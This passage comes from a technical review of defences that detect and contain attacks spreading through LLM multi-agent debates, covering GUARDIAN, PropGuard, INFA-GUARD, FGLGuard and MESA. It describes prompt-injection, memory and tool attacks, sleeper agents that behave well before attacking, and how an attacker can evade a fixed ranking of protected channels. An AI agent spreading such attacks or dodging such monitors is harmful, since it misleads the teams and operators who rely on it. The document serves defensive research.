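where n is the number of agents, x is an agent's actual embedding, x with a hat is the rebuilt one, and the last term is the cross-entropy for predicting whether each possible edge exists. The same comparison between original and rebuilt graph yields each agent's anomaly score. GUARDIAN worked best with α between 0.3 and 0.5, which gives the connections at least as much weight as the texts.

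### How history could help GUARDIAN

In the debates that Zhou, Wang and Yang tested, each agent receives the other agents' solutions. If all agents read one another and the network includes self-loops, as the standard GCN does, every agent averages over the same texts and gets the same vector. The later steps, as described, do not distinguish the agents, so GUARDIAN reconstructs the same text for all of them. An agent's score then depends only on how far its actual text is from this shared reconstruction.

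If three of four agents argue for Mercury (0) and one for Venus (1), the shared reconstruction with the smallest squared error is 0.25. The error is 0.56 for the Venus agent and 0.06 for the others, which correctly singles out the Venus agent. If two more agents switch to Venus, the best shared reconstruction becomes 0.75, and the last Mercury agent has the largest error. Memory of the first round could prevent this mistake by keeping the reconstruction at 0.25, so that each Venus agent has an error of 0.56 and the Mercury agent has 0.06. However, the training loss rewards an accurate reconstruction of the current round, which pushes the value toward 0.75.

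GUARDIAN also trains as the conversation proceeds. In each new round, it continues training on the merged graphs of the current and earlier rounds, leaving out the agents it has already removed. It therefore doesn't need a separate set of conversations for training, but the network also learns to rebuild any harmful text it hasn't detected.

### The information bottleneck

To stop the network from memorising every detail, Zhou, Wang and Yang add an information-bottleneck term to the loss:

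$$\mathcal{L}_{GIB} = I(X_t; Z_t) - \beta\, I(Z_t; Y_t)$$

The function I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Minimising the first part discards detail from the texts X, while the second part rewards keeping what matters for the outcome Y of the collaboration. GUARDIAN has no labels for Y, so the reconstruction loss replaces the second part in the paper's appendix. In practice, the objective is the reconstruction loss plus γ times the first part, which penalises retained detail.

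The appendix gives γ = λ/(1 + β), where λ is the weight of the bottleneck in the total loss, but the substitution leads to λ/(1 + λβ). The error has little practical effect because the experiments vary γ directly.

More seriously, the paper misapplies the data processing inequality in its proof that the bottleneck limits the flow of information between agents and so prevents cascades of errors. The proof uses the inequality to conclude that two agents' texts share no more information than one text shares with a compressed version of the other. The inequality gives the reverse bound, since compression cannot add information. The compression also takes place inside the detector, so it does not change the messages that agents read.

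### Removing an agent every round

As formally defined, GUARDIAN removes agents whose score exceeds a threshold, but in the description of the procedure, it removes the highest-scoring agent in each round. In one example with a mathematics question, GUARDIAN removed the planted attacker after the first round and an agent with a hallucinated answer after the second. The remaining two agents agreed on the correct answer.

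This rule also removes agents when there is no attacker. On a task about the biographies of computer scientists, teams of four averaged 9.00 language model calls with each of three models, whether or not an attacker was planted. This is the expected number if four agents answer in the first round, three in the second and two in the third.

Zhou, Wang and Yang report that, with extra weight on early rounds, the removed agent was faulty in about 80% of cases on average. The rate was highest, at 92% to 95%, on FEVER, a test in which agents check claims against evidence. Teams running on GPT-3.5-turbo gave the right final answer to only about a third of the FEVER questions, so removing agents at random might often have removed a faulty one too.

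### GUARDIAN with and without history

GUARDIAN.s, a variant that uses only the current round's graph, is the closest thing to an ablation of time. Zhou, Wang and Yang compared it with GUARDIAN on 100 questions from each dataset, with three runs. In the first condition there was no attacker, so the agents could spread only their own hallucinations. In the second, one agent received malicious instructions in the first round. In the third, the experimenters altered the messages that one agent received between rounds 1 and 2.

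Across these conditions, with three datasets and three language models, the version with history gave more accurate final answers in 25 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage was small, at about 1.4 percentage points. All 27 comparisons used teams of four. With GPT-3.5-turbo on MATH, a set of competition problems, the advantage disappeared in larger teams:

| Number of agents | Accuracy, current round only | Accuracy, with history |
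|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.2% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 51.2% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 47.2% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 45.5% |

The paper's appendix repeats the comparison on three more datasets. Using history improved performance on all four datasets in teams of four, but in only 7 of the 16 comparisons with other team sizes. Zhou, Wang and Yang nevertheless describe the performance as consistent across team sizes. With Llama 3.1 8B as the agents' model, using history raised performance by 1.7 points on MATH and 2.4 on FEVER but lowered it by 4.7 on MMLU.

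Even the small advantage in teams of four may not come from better detection. With GPT-4o on MMLU and no attacker, the version with history averaged 3.25 calls for four agents, so some episodes must have ended before every agent had answered once, when there was no history to use. In the seven-agent MATH test, the version with history averaged 6.80 calls and the version without it averaged 15.33. Memory alone hardly explains this gap, because the two versions should behave alike in the first round. The two versions also gave the agents very different amounts of discussion, which could itself affect accuracy.

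The published accuracies are another reason for doubt. An average over three runs of 100 questions must end in .0, .3 or .7 when rounded to one decimal place, but many of the figures, such as 57.2% and 84.9%, do not. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

History also does not account for most of GUARDIAN's improvement over an ordinary debate. When one GPT-4o agent received malicious instructions on MMLU, accuracy was 70.2% in an undefended debate, 80.5% with GUARDIAN.s, which does not use history, and 81.5% with GUARDIAN. DyLAN, a framework that selects agents and stops once they agree but has no attack detector, reached 80.1%.

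### PropGuard's graph of events

In PropGuard, each node represents one agent in one round. A temporal edge connects an agent's node to that agent's node in the next round. A communication edge connects a sender's node to the receiver's node in the next round, if the receiver used the message. The quiz example has 12 nodes, 8 temporal edges and 8 communication edges. The graph now shows the error's path from agent 2 in round 1 to agent 3 in round 2 and then agent 4 in round 3.

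This layout also separates cause from effect when agents talk in both directions. If agents 2 and 3 exchange harmful messages and each has only one node, harmful arrows run both ways between them. With a node per round, every arrow leads to a later round, so the earliest harmful text has no harmful text leading into it. PropGuard uses this rule to find the source of an attack. However, the graph is larger, since eight agents over three rounds need 24 nodes instead of eight.

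PropGuard attaches two sets of features to the same graph. In the response view, a node contains only an embedding of what the agent wrote in that round. In the full-state view, it also contains the messages the agent received, its memory and the output of its tools. The nodes match one to one, so a risk score from the response view applies directly to the corresponding node in the full-state view.

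The scorer is a small graph attention network that runs on the response view and distinguishes temporal from communication edges. Yan and colleagues first trained it without attack labels, by corrupting some node features at random and having the network find them. They then trained it on labeled attack graphs with cross-entropy loss, plus a term that encourages neighbours to have consistent scores. That term may make attackers and victims harder to tell apart, since they are often neighbours.

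The scorer does not decide which agents are harmful. It only supplies the three highest-scoring nodes as starting points for a search.

### An inspector that follows suspicious paths

A second model, which Yan and colleagues call the inspector, carries out the search. It is a 4-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3.5. From each starting node, it has access to the surrounding part of the full-state graph, including the texts and risk scores. At each step, it adds one neighbouring node to a set of suspicious nodes or stops. It can follow edges in either direction, so it can move from a late symptom back to an earlier cause. PropGuard merges the sets from the three searches.

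Yan and colleagues trained the inspector with reinforcement learning. For each starting node it produced eight searches, and the training made searches with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward for a search is

$$R = \lambda_1 F_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_v \big(p(v) - c\big)$$

where the sum runs over the nodes found, p is the scorer's risk score, c is a fixed cost per node, and the two λ are weights. F₁ combines precision, the share of the found nodes that are harmful, with recall, the share of the harmful nodes that the search found. It is twice their product divided by their sum.

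In the quiz, 6 of the 12 nodes contain the false answer. If a search finds 3 of these and one harmless node, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5 and F₁ is 0.6. Leaving out the harmless node would raise F₁ to 0.67. The first part of the reward treats all harmful nodes alike, so finding the original source earns no more than finding a late victim.

After the search, GPT-4o-mini judges each suspicious node. PropGuard then repairs the apparent sources and reruns the affected parts of the conversation.

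Two examples in the paper show the scorer at its best and worst, both with three attackers among eight agents. In a prompt-injection attack, the attackers scored 1.000 in every round. The honest agents scored 0 in the first round, but most rose to between 0.62 and 0.93 by the third as they adopted the false answer. Keeping the rounds apart clearly helped here, because PropGuard breaks ties in favor of nodes from earlier rounds and so started from the three attackers' first messages.

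In a memory attack, no agent scored above 0.001 in the first round. The last-round scores were misleading because four of the five honest agents scored between 0.97 and 1.00, higher than the three attackers, who scored between 0.82 and 0.84. All three starting points were honest agents. Yan and colleagues call these agents influenced, but two of them had given the correct answer in every round.

The search still reached all three attackers, but it included 20 of the 24 nodes. GPT-4o-mini then cleared four of those 20, and PropGuard chose four agents for repair, one of whom was honest. Because the search had ruled out so few nodes, the language model did much of the detection in this case.

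### PropGuard against the other defences

Yan and colleagues compared the defences on five attack tests in four topologies, with GPT-4o-mini as the agents' model. The table gives their results for prompt injection on CSQA in the chain topology, and the mean ASR over all 20 combinations.

| Defence | ASR, CSQA in a chain | Task success rate, CSQA in a chain | Mean ASR, all 20 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
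| None | 52.0% | 46.7% | 41% |
| G-Safeguard | 26.7% | 75.0% | 21% |
| GUARDIAN | 31.3% | 70.0% | 22% |
| INFA-GUARD | 29.7% | 71.7% | 19% |
| PropGuard | 16.0% | 75.0% | 11% |

PropGuard had the lowest ASR of these defences in all 20 combinations, but in the chain its task success rate was no higher than G-Safeguard's. Most of the percentages fit a sample of 60 tasks with five honest agents each. If that was the sample, both systems succeeded on 45 of the 60 tasks, although PropGuard left fewer agents misled.

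Modeling time gave GUARDIAN no general advantage over G-Safeguard, which had the lower ASR in 12 of the 20 combinations. The comparison does not isolate the effect of modeling time, because G-Safeguard learns from labeled attacks and GUARDIAN does not. Learning from those labels may have helped more than modeling the order of events.

As part of the comparison, Yan and colleagues trained the inspector only on random graphs and then used it unchanged on chains, trees and stars. Averaged over the five attack tests, the ASR was 10.3% in random graphs, 9.9% in chains, 10.1% in trees and 12.1% in stars. The search worked almost as well on the new topologies, perhaps because the inspector processes only a small neighbourhood at a time. Yan and colleagues state this training restriction for the inspector but not for the scorer.

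The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar tasks. Yan and colleagues criticise earlier detectors for depending on particular tasks and present results on several datasets, but they report no experiment that holds a whole task out of training.

### Which parts account for the lead

None of PropGuard's ablations removes the temporal edges or merges an agent's rounds into one node. The tests in random graphs do show how much other parts contribute:

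| Version of PropGuard | ASR, CSQA | ASR, tool attack | ASR, memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18.3% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Without full-state view | 33.7% | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| Without risk scores | 31.0% | 18.0% | 20.3% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 26.7% | 14.7% | 16.7% |
| Without language-model diagnosis | 24.3% | 12.0% | 13.7% |
| Pruning instead of repair | 22.7% | 10.3% | 11.3% |

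Removing the full-state view caused the largest loss. The remaining version still had a node for each agent in each round, but it could use only the agents' responses, much like GUARDIAN. Its ASR was higher than GUARDIAN's in all three tests and higher than G-Safeguard's in two. PropGuard's lead therefore seems to depend heavily on access to memories, tool outputs and received messages. The temporal graph may help to organise this evidence, but the graph alone was not enough to keep PropGuard ahead.

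A comparison of search methods comes closer to testing the value of the connections. One alternative to the inspector took the nodes with the highest risk scores. Another, called greedy, started from the three highest-scoring nodes and repeatedly added the neighbour with the highest score. Diagnosis and repair stayed the same. Greedy search lowered the ASR from 31.0% to 27.3% on CSQA, from 24.0% to 18.7% under tool attacks and from 27.3% to 21.0% under memory attacks. A search that followed the edges but ignored the scores did worse than no search at all. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of temporal and communication edges.

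Evidence from related systems suggests that representing time has some benefit. *DynaTrust* (2026) describes a defence against sleeper agents, which behave well at first and attack later. The defence adjusts its trust in each agent as the conversation proceeds. A variant with only an auditor that keeps no record of past behaviour had a defence success rate below 8%. That variant also lacked the system's consensus step, so missing memory may not be the only cause of the low rate.

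*TH-GNN* (2026), from a neighbouring field, presents a graph network that detects fake accounts run by language-model agents to manipulate product recommendations. Removing only its temporal part lowered the F₁ score from 0.872 to 0.821, the largest drop of any ablation in the paper, and raised the false-alarm rate from 4.1% to 6.5%. But this part measures the intervals between events and detects sudden bursts of activity. A multi-agent system with synchronised rounds has no such irregular timing, so the same benefit may not carry over.

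## How are edges scored, and what is done about a high score?

Scoring each edge lets an operator block one of an agent's channels and leave the others open. A risk score for the whole agent does not show which of its messages to stop. In the quiz, nobody tampered with agent 3, yet its edge to agent 4 carries the false answer that decides the outcome. Agent 3 might also hold facts that other agents need. Wang and colleagues assess the agents at the end of each round and cut every outgoing edge of a flagged agent, which also blocks its useful messages.

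Channels also differ in importance. A false message to agent 4 can spoil the final answer directly, while the same message to an agent whose output nobody reads does little harm. An edge score can therefore measure either how likely a channel is to be carrying an attack or how much damage an attack on that channel would do.

### Scoring edges during an attack

GUARDIAN, by Zhou and colleagues, can flag badly rebuilt edges as well as agents, but it responds by removing agents.

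*TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses edge scores to change the graph. Its spatio-temporal graph network follows the conversation across agents and rounds, and computes a risk entropy for each node and an attack conductivity for each edge. The method uses these scores to prune high-risk edges and isolate compromised communities (groups of connected agents).

The paper's abstract gives no formula for conductivity or node risk entropy. "Conductivity" suggests a measure of how easily an attack passes along an edge. "Entropy" is harder to interpret because it normally measures uncertainty. An agent with a 50% chance of being harmful has an entropy of 1 bit, while one with a 95% chance has only 0.29 bits. If node risk entropy were ordinary entropy, the most obvious attackers would get low values, so the measure probably includes something else.

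Huang and colleagues, who developed TopoSHIELD, report that it reduces toxicity by 58% on GPT-4o with a success rate above 90%, and that it outperforms existing defences. In the abstract, they do not give the undefended success rate or say whether the 58% is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points.

### Ranking channels before an attack

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks a system's channels by estimated damage instead of likelihood, before any attack occurs. An operator who can't check every message can use the ranking to decide where to start. MESA uses no neural network of its own.

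Six of its eight measures come from the graph alone. Three raise an edge's score: the number of shortest routes that use the edge, the length of the best detour around it, and whether it has no detour. The other three lower the score: the number of connections at the edge's busier end, the sender's number of outgoing edges, and the receiver's number of incoming edges. The reasoning is that well-connected agents can compare what they read.

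The remaining two measures come from probes on ordinary tasks without an attack. One probe removes the edge and records the drop in accuracy. The other keeps the edge but replaces its messages with empty filler.

MESA converts each measure except the yes-or-no one into a rank from 0 to 1 within the system. It then takes a plain average:

$$\text{MESA}(e) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{f}\tilde{r}_f(e)$$

where r with a tilde is the rank of edge e on measure f, reversed for the three measures that lower the score.

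Suppose that in the quiz only agent 3 can look up the length of a planet's year, and agent 4 relies on what it receives. Removing or masking the edge from 3 to 4 then lowers accuracy, and doing the same to any other edge has no effect. With evenly spaced ranks, the scores are:

| Edge | Shortest routes using it | Best detour | Score from graph measures | Score with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 2 | none | 0.61 | 0.54 |
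| 1 → 4 | 1 | 3 arrows | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 2 → 3 | 3 | none | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 3 → 4 | 2 | none | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The graph measures rank the edge from 2 to 3 highest, as it lies on the most routes. With the probes included, the edge from 3 to 4 narrowly ranks first. Only ranks count, so the result would be the same whether masking that edge lowered accuracy by 5 points or 50.

Probes on harmless tasks can miss vulnerable edges. In the original quiz, agent 3 had the right answer before it read anything from agent 2. Masking agent 2's messages would therefore not reduce accuracy, but a false message on the same edge made agent 3 change its answer. The probes measure how much an agent's accuracy depends on a message, which may differ from how easily a false message changes its answer.

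### How concentrated the damage is

To measure actual damage, Li and colleagues ran each task normally and then again with false content on each channel in turn. An attack counted as successful if it turned a correct outcome into an incorrect one. In their main setting, customer service, five agents decide on refunds, exchanges and warranty claims, and each sees only the records or has only the authority its role requires. The 20 tasks have known correct decisions.

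The top 20% of channels, ranked by how often these attacks succeeded, accounted for 59% of all successes. Nobody can use this ranking before an attack, because it depends on the attack results. The 59% figure probably overstates the concentration somewhat, since channels where attacks succeeded by luck move to the top.

MESA's own ranking captured part of this concentration. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that entered through the selected channels:

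| Nominal share of channels selected | Random choice | Graph measures only | MESA | Sorted by attack results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5 | 16.9 | 33.9 | 39.6 |
| 20% | 22.0 | 24.9 | 42.9 | 59 |

The 59% may come from a larger set of models than the other figures. The number of selected channels is rounded up, so the actual share can exceed the budget. In a chain of five agents, both budgets round up to one of the four channels, or 25%. This is why random selection covers more than 10% of the attacks at the 10% budget.

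The graph measures alone did little better than chance, so most of MESA's advantage comes from the two probes. Li and colleagues also tried learning the weights from attack results. Averaged over all budgets, coverage on new topologies was 0.630 with learned weights and 0.650 with equal weights. With only the two probes, the learned version reached 0.641, so the six graph measures seem to add little.

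MESA needs no attack results from the system it protects, but its designers used attack results to choose the measures. They dropped one measure, the distance from the receiver to the final decision, after it lowered coverage by 4.4 points on customer-service tasks, the same kind of task as in the table.

A ranking also has less room to help when agents have other sources of information, because they can often correct a single false message. The average attack success rate per channel was about 35% for customer service in a chain, but only about 10% in a mesh, where every agent hears every other. It was at most 7% when identical agents debated a question that all of them could see.

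This seems to contradict *NetSafe* (2025), which found that larger and highly connected systems are more vulnerable to adversarial spread. The results may differ because MESA's basic test corrupts only one channel, while an attacker who controls an agent can use all its outgoing channels, which in a five-agent mesh is four of the 20 channels.

### Checking only the important channels

Li and colleagues then placed a detector on the selected channels to check whether the receiver's other evidence supports a message's claims. If the detector flags a message, the system replaces it with a neutral placeholder and regenerates the rest of the conversation.

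| Placement of the detector | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of channels | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| MESA's top 20% | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All channels | 34.0% | 90.9% |

MESA's placement achieved nearly the full benefit of this detector with about a fifth of the checks. But two thirds of the attacks succeeded even with a check on every channel, so the detector itself was the main weakness. The detector may be poorly suited to the channels that matter most, because when only one agent has certain information, the receiver has no other evidence to check it against.

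Many of the most damaging channels are hard for an attacker to reach. False content from internal agents, such as the supervisor, succeeded about 70% of the time in a ring, compared with 5% to 18% for content from the customer-facing agent or the database agent. When the attacker could use only reachable channels, protecting the top one lowered the success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in a hub and from 5% to 3% in a chain. It made no difference in rings, meshes or a mixed topology.

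A fixed ranking can also help an attacker. In sparse topologies with two protected channels and three attacked ones, the attack success rate was 9.2% when the attacker chose the top-ranked channels and 58.3% when it avoided the protected ones. Protecting two channels drawn at random from the top four lowered the success rate to 47.8% for the attacker that avoided protected channels, but raised it to 12.8% for the one that chose the top-ranked channels.

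### Cutting edges and isolating groups

MESA's probes also indicate how much the system would lose if a channel were cut. A high score often means that the system depends on the channel, so it is better to add a check there than to cut the channel unnecessarily.

Cutting agent 2's edge after round 1 stops the false answer before it spreads. After round 2, the same cut is too late, because agent 3 already argues for Venus and can still reach agent 4. The defence would then have to cut agent 3's edge as well, and agent 4 would lose any useful information from agent 3.

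Isolation treats agents 2 and 3 as a group and separates them from the rest. If this means removing every edge across the group's boundary, agent 4 hears only from agent 1. This is useful against attackers who keep persuading one another, because the defence doesn't have to work out which of them started it. But it also stops any honest agent in the group from sending messages to agents outside it. In the quiz, it would cut the edge from agent 1 to agent 2, so the group would no longer receive the correct answer from outside.

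According to Yan and colleagues, INFA-GUARD keeps the edges but replaces the agents it identifies as attackers and corrects the outputs of infected agents.

### The highest score among an agent and its senders

FGLGuard decides whether to release an agent's action from more than that agent's own score, because unsafe content often starts with an earlier agent. Yu and colleagues use the highest score among the agent and everyone who sends to it directly:

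$$\hat{s}_j = \max\Big(s_j,\ \max_{i:A_{ij}=1} s_i\Big)$$

In the earlier example, the four agents have risk scores of 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6. Agent 4's own score is below the threshold, but it inherits 0.8 from agent 3, so the guard blocks its answer. The paper calls the resulting score "corroborated", although it requires only one high score, not agreement between agents.

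The graph network already includes information from the senders, but its weighted average can dilute one suspicious sender among several harmless ones. Taking the maximum avoids this, but it covers only immediate senders, so agent 2's score does not count directly towards agent 4's. The rule has no effect on an agent with no senders.

The cost is a higher false-positive rate. Take a harmless agent with three harmless senders, and suppose that each of the four scores has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

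$$1 - 0.95^4 = 0.185$$

or 18.5%. In practice, the scores are not independent because the network mixes information between neighbours. If all four always rose and fell together, the rate would stay at 5%.

Yu and colleagues prove that, at a fixed threshold, the rule never lowers the number of detections or false positives. They therefore set the threshold so that the combined score stays within their cap on false positives. In the independent example, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5% means that each harmless score can exceed the new threshold only 1.3% of the time. If harmless scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold would need to rise from 0.95 to 0.987. An unsafe agent with a score of 0.97 and low-scoring senders would then go undetected, although the original rule would have caught it.

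After recalibration with the cap at 5%, FGLGuard blocked between 0% and 5% of harmless episodes on six sets of general tasks. But the same threshold may not suit a different topology. In the independent example, an agent with seven senders would have a false-positive rate of 9.75%, compared with 1.3% for an agent with none.

When the detector scores whole episodes, FGLGuard's AUROC figures use the final agent's own score, so they do not test the rule. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with rewriting.

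### One chance to rewrite

When FGLGuard blocks an answer, it gives the agent one chance to revise it, with instructions to remove anything unsafe and still complete the legitimate part of the task. FGLGuard scores the revision by the same rule and either releases it or sends a fixed refusal.

Only 6 of 74 revisions passed, and the inherited score may be one reason. If agent 3's score caused the block, a new answer from agent 4 doesn't change that score unless a path leads back from agent 4 to agent 3. In the quiz, agent 4 could correct its answer to Mercury and still inherit a score of 0.8.

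That cannot be the only reason, because a second version, which apparently rechecked only the answering agent's own score, also passed 6 of 74. FGLGuard averages over three rounds, so the revision probably makes up only a third of the detector's input about that agent.

Yu and colleagues tested these options on 400 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of safety tests for agents. They measured safety as the share of episodes that were harmless or blocked, and completion as the share of legitimate tasks that the agents finished.

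| What FGLGuard checks | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, no rewrite | 0.645 | 0.725 |
| Final answer and tool calls | 0.655 | 0.664 |
| Final answer, rewrite rechecked with senders' scores | 0.647 | 0.772 |

With the second type of recheck, safety was 0.620. The difference from 0.647 is about 11 episodes. Six released revisions could not explain all of that, so some of it must come from other differences between the runs.

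Yu and colleagues guarded only the final answer on this test because checking tool calls interrupted harmless work. But a tool may already have deleted a file or sent a message before the answer is checked. The safety measure still counts such an episode as safe if FGLGuard blocks the answer, so it can overstate how much harm the guard prevents.

### Repairing the source and replaying the rest

PropGuard, by Yan and colleagues, tries to restore the conversation. For each harmful node its search finds, a language model identifies the cause as a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself. PropGuard then repairs only the sources, the harmful nodes that no other harmful node leads into. Depending on the cause, it may suppress an instruction, clean a memory, or regenerate a tool's output or an agent's response. It then reruns, in order, every later node that the source could have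 influenced.

In the quiz, the source is agent 2's message in round 1. PropGuard repairs that message and replays five later ones: agent 2's in rounds 2 and 3, agent 3's in rounds 2 and 3, and agent 4's in round 3. The other six messages do not change. Agent 4 can now use any correct information from agents 2 and 3, which it could not do after a cut.

Yan and colleagues compared repair with pruning in random graphs. Repair gave higher task success in all three tests:

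| Attack | Pruning | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Tool attack | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Memory attack | 85.0% | 93.3% |

If each test used 60 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the differences are four, six and five tasks.

Replay saves less work in a dense graph. In the prompt-injection example with eight agents, the three attackers acted in the first of three rounds and could together reach every agent by the second. If the agents used all the messages they received, PropGuard had to repair three responses and replay 16, so it kept only five of the original 24. The agents changed from a unanimous wrong answer to the right one, but this took almost a complete new run without the attack.

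The repair can fail if PropGuard misses the true source of an attack, though it found most of the true sources in tests with known attackers. If the language model wrongly judges agent 2 harmless, agent 3's first false answer has no harmful node leading into it and becomes the apparent source. PropGuard could regenerate that answer, but agent 2's false message would still be among the inputs unless the repair also removed it. Replay also can't reverse an action outside the conversation, such as an email that an agent has already sent.

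## Which agents should the detector learn to flag, and from what labels?

PropGuard repairs the source of an attack, INFA-GUARD treats attackers and infected agents differently, and FGLGuard only has to decide whether an answer is safe to release. A detector can learn a distinction from labels only if the labels contain it. For the quiz example after round 3, three ways of labelling give different results:

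| Agent | Argues for | Planted-attacker label | INFA-GUARD's label | Copied episode verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mercury | harmless | harmless | unsafe |
| 2 (seed attacker) | Venus | attacker | attacker | unsafe |
| 3 | Venus | harmless | infected | unsafe |
| 4 | Venus | harmless | infected | unsafe |

BlindGuard and XG-Guard use no attack labels. They learn from conversations without attackers, then flag the agents that differ most from their peers.

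### Labels from planted attackers

When experimenters plant the attackers, they know the correct label for every node without extra labeling work. G-Safeguard is trained on such labels. In the quiz, its training loss penalizes a high score for agent 3, even though agent 3 argues for the same false answer as agent 2. The network therefore has to learn a feature that separates attackers from their victims. That feature could be the order of events, but it could also be the persuasive wording that the experimenters requested in their prompt.

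The label records what the experimenters did to an agent, not how the agent behaved, so a planted agent that ignores its malicious instructions still counts as an attacker. Such labels exist only for staged attacks, so the detector learns the kinds of attack its trainers thought of.

### Why infected agents get their own label

INFA-GUARD adds a label for infected agents because they keep spreading the error. According to Zhou and colleagues, the position of infected agents in the graph also helps locate the attacker, since the error must have reached them from an agent whose messages they read.

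The two kinds of agent also need different remedies. A seed attacker's prompt, memory or tools are corrupted, so it will probably go on producing harmful text whatever it reads. An infected agent's components are intact, but it has accepted a false message. It can recover once it receives correct information, and removing it would leave the team with one fewer working agent.

The extra label is harder to get, because the trainer has to judge each agent's output in round 0 and again later. For memory attacks, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each answer with the known correct one. An honest agent that was wrong from the start gets neither label, even if it gives the attacker's answer.

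### How INFA-GUARD tells the two apart

INFA-GUARD describes each agent by three vectors: its latest text embedding, the change since the previous round, and the average over all rounds. If we replace the embedding with 1 for an answer of Venus and 0 for Mercury, then after round 3 agent 2 has the values 1, 0 and 1, agent 3 has 1, 0 and 0.67, and agent 4 has 1, 1 and 0.33. All three agents now answer Venus, but the change and the average show which ones switched and roughly when.

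After the graph layers, two separate scoring functions estimate the probability that an agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. Each has its own cross-entropy loss. A third term in the loss penalises an "infected" prediction for an agent with no suspicious senders:

$$\mathcal{L}_{topo} = \mathbb{E}\Big[P_{i}^{inf}\,\big(1-\max_{j} P_{j}^{atk}\big)^2\big(1-\max_{j} P_{j}^{inf}\big)^2\Big]$$

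Here the two P values are the predicted probabilities, and j runs over the agents that send to agent i. Suppose agent i has an infection probability of 0.8. If the highest attack or infection probability among its senders is 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If one sender has an attack probability of 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.006. But a sender with an infection probability of 0.8 also reduces it to 0.03, so when two harmless agents that read each other are both wrongly flagged, each false alarm can lower the penalty on the other.

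INFA-GUARD applies the same reasoning again after scoring. It smooths each agent's infection probability over time, giving the newest value a weight of 0.3. An agent predicted to be infected keeps that status if it has a flagged neighbour. If it has no flagged neighbour, INFA-GUARD clears it when it is more than two steps from any flagged attacker and its infection probability shows almost no upward trend. If such an agent is within two steps of a flagged attacker, or its infection probability is clearly rising, INFA-GUARD also flags its most suspicious neighbour.

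An agent classified as harmless can still trigger this search if its smoothed probability rises by 0.05 in a round, which happens when a new prediction is 0.17 above the previous smoothed value. The published rule sets no minimum score for the neighbour that is then flagged. INFA-GUARD may therefore flag an innocent sender when an agent changes its answer through its own mistake.

The defense replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that has the lowest attack probability, including its role, memory and tools. If the replaced agent had a unique role, the team loses that specialist. A language model rewrites the replies of infected agents.

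### INFA-GUARD's results

Zhou and colleagues report the following agent-level ASR after three rounds in random topologies, in percent. The last column of each group is INFA-GUARD.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini: none | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD | Qwen3-235B: none | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 | 79.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 58.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
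| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Tool attack | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Memory attack | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 | 44.0 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

INFA-GUARD matched or beat G-Safeguard everywhere. The paper's claim that it had the lowest ASR in every scenario is slightly too strong, because AgentSafe, a defence based on access control, had a lower ASR (0.3%) for tool attacks on Qwen3 agents. INFA-GUARD also worked in larger teams without retraining. After three rounds, the ASR was 9.1% with 20 agents and 9.2% with 50, compared with 20.9% and 17.3% without a defence.

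These results do not show how well INFA-GUARD recognises attackers or infected agents. The paper gives no AUROC or error rate for either, and the remedy alone could produce much of the improvement. The rewriting model is GPT-4o, which is prompted to give the correct answer to the question. A team of GPT-4o-mini agents therefore gets help from a stronger model, and G-Safeguard provides no such help.

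An ablation by Zhou and colleagues also suggests this. They removed six parts of the system one at a time, and removing the remedy raised the ASR the most, to 12.9%. The other parts, including the separate labels, also helped, but less. A fairer test of the labels would give G-Safeguard the same replacement and rewriting steps.

### One verdict copied to every agent

FGLGuard learns from labels on whole episodes. Another language model, acting as a judge, labels each episode safe or unsafe based on its complete record. Yu and colleagues copy this label to every agent in the episode because it doesn't identify which agents were responsible.

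They checked the choice by labelling only the agent that delivers the final answer. The average AUROC over five training runs was 0.708 with copied labels and 0.705 with final-agent labels, a negligible difference. Both AUROCs measure how well the final agent's score predicts the verdict on the episode, so the check shows that copying does not harm the detection of unsafe episodes, but not whether the detector found the guilty agent.

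Suppose a detector gives every agent a score of 0.9 in unsafe episodes and 0.1 in safe ones. Its AUROC for episodes is 1, but all four agents tie within an unsafe episode, so picking the attacker is a one-in-four guess. Training on copied labels favours this behaviour. In the quiz episode, scoring all four agents at 0.9 gives an average training loss of 0.11, while scoring the attacker, agent 2, at 0.9 and the others at 0.1 gives a loss of 1.75.

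Labelling only the final agent doesn't solve the problem either. The final agent in the quiz is agent 4, a victim that received no messages directly from the attacker.

This may not matter for FGLGuard's main use, blocking unsafe final answers, which requires detecting a bad episode but not identifying the agent that caused it. An operator who wanted to remove or repair an agent would need better evidence than these scores.

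Yu and colleagues tested FGLGuard on individual agents in two sets of memory attacks with planted attackers. Its AUROC was 0.883 on CSQA questions and 0.944 on PoisonRAG, compared with 0.835 and 0.922 for a G-Safeguard model that they retrained on the same kind of data. Every agent in those sets has its own label, so these tests don't measure what a detector can learn from copied verdicts.

### How BlindGuard learns without attacks

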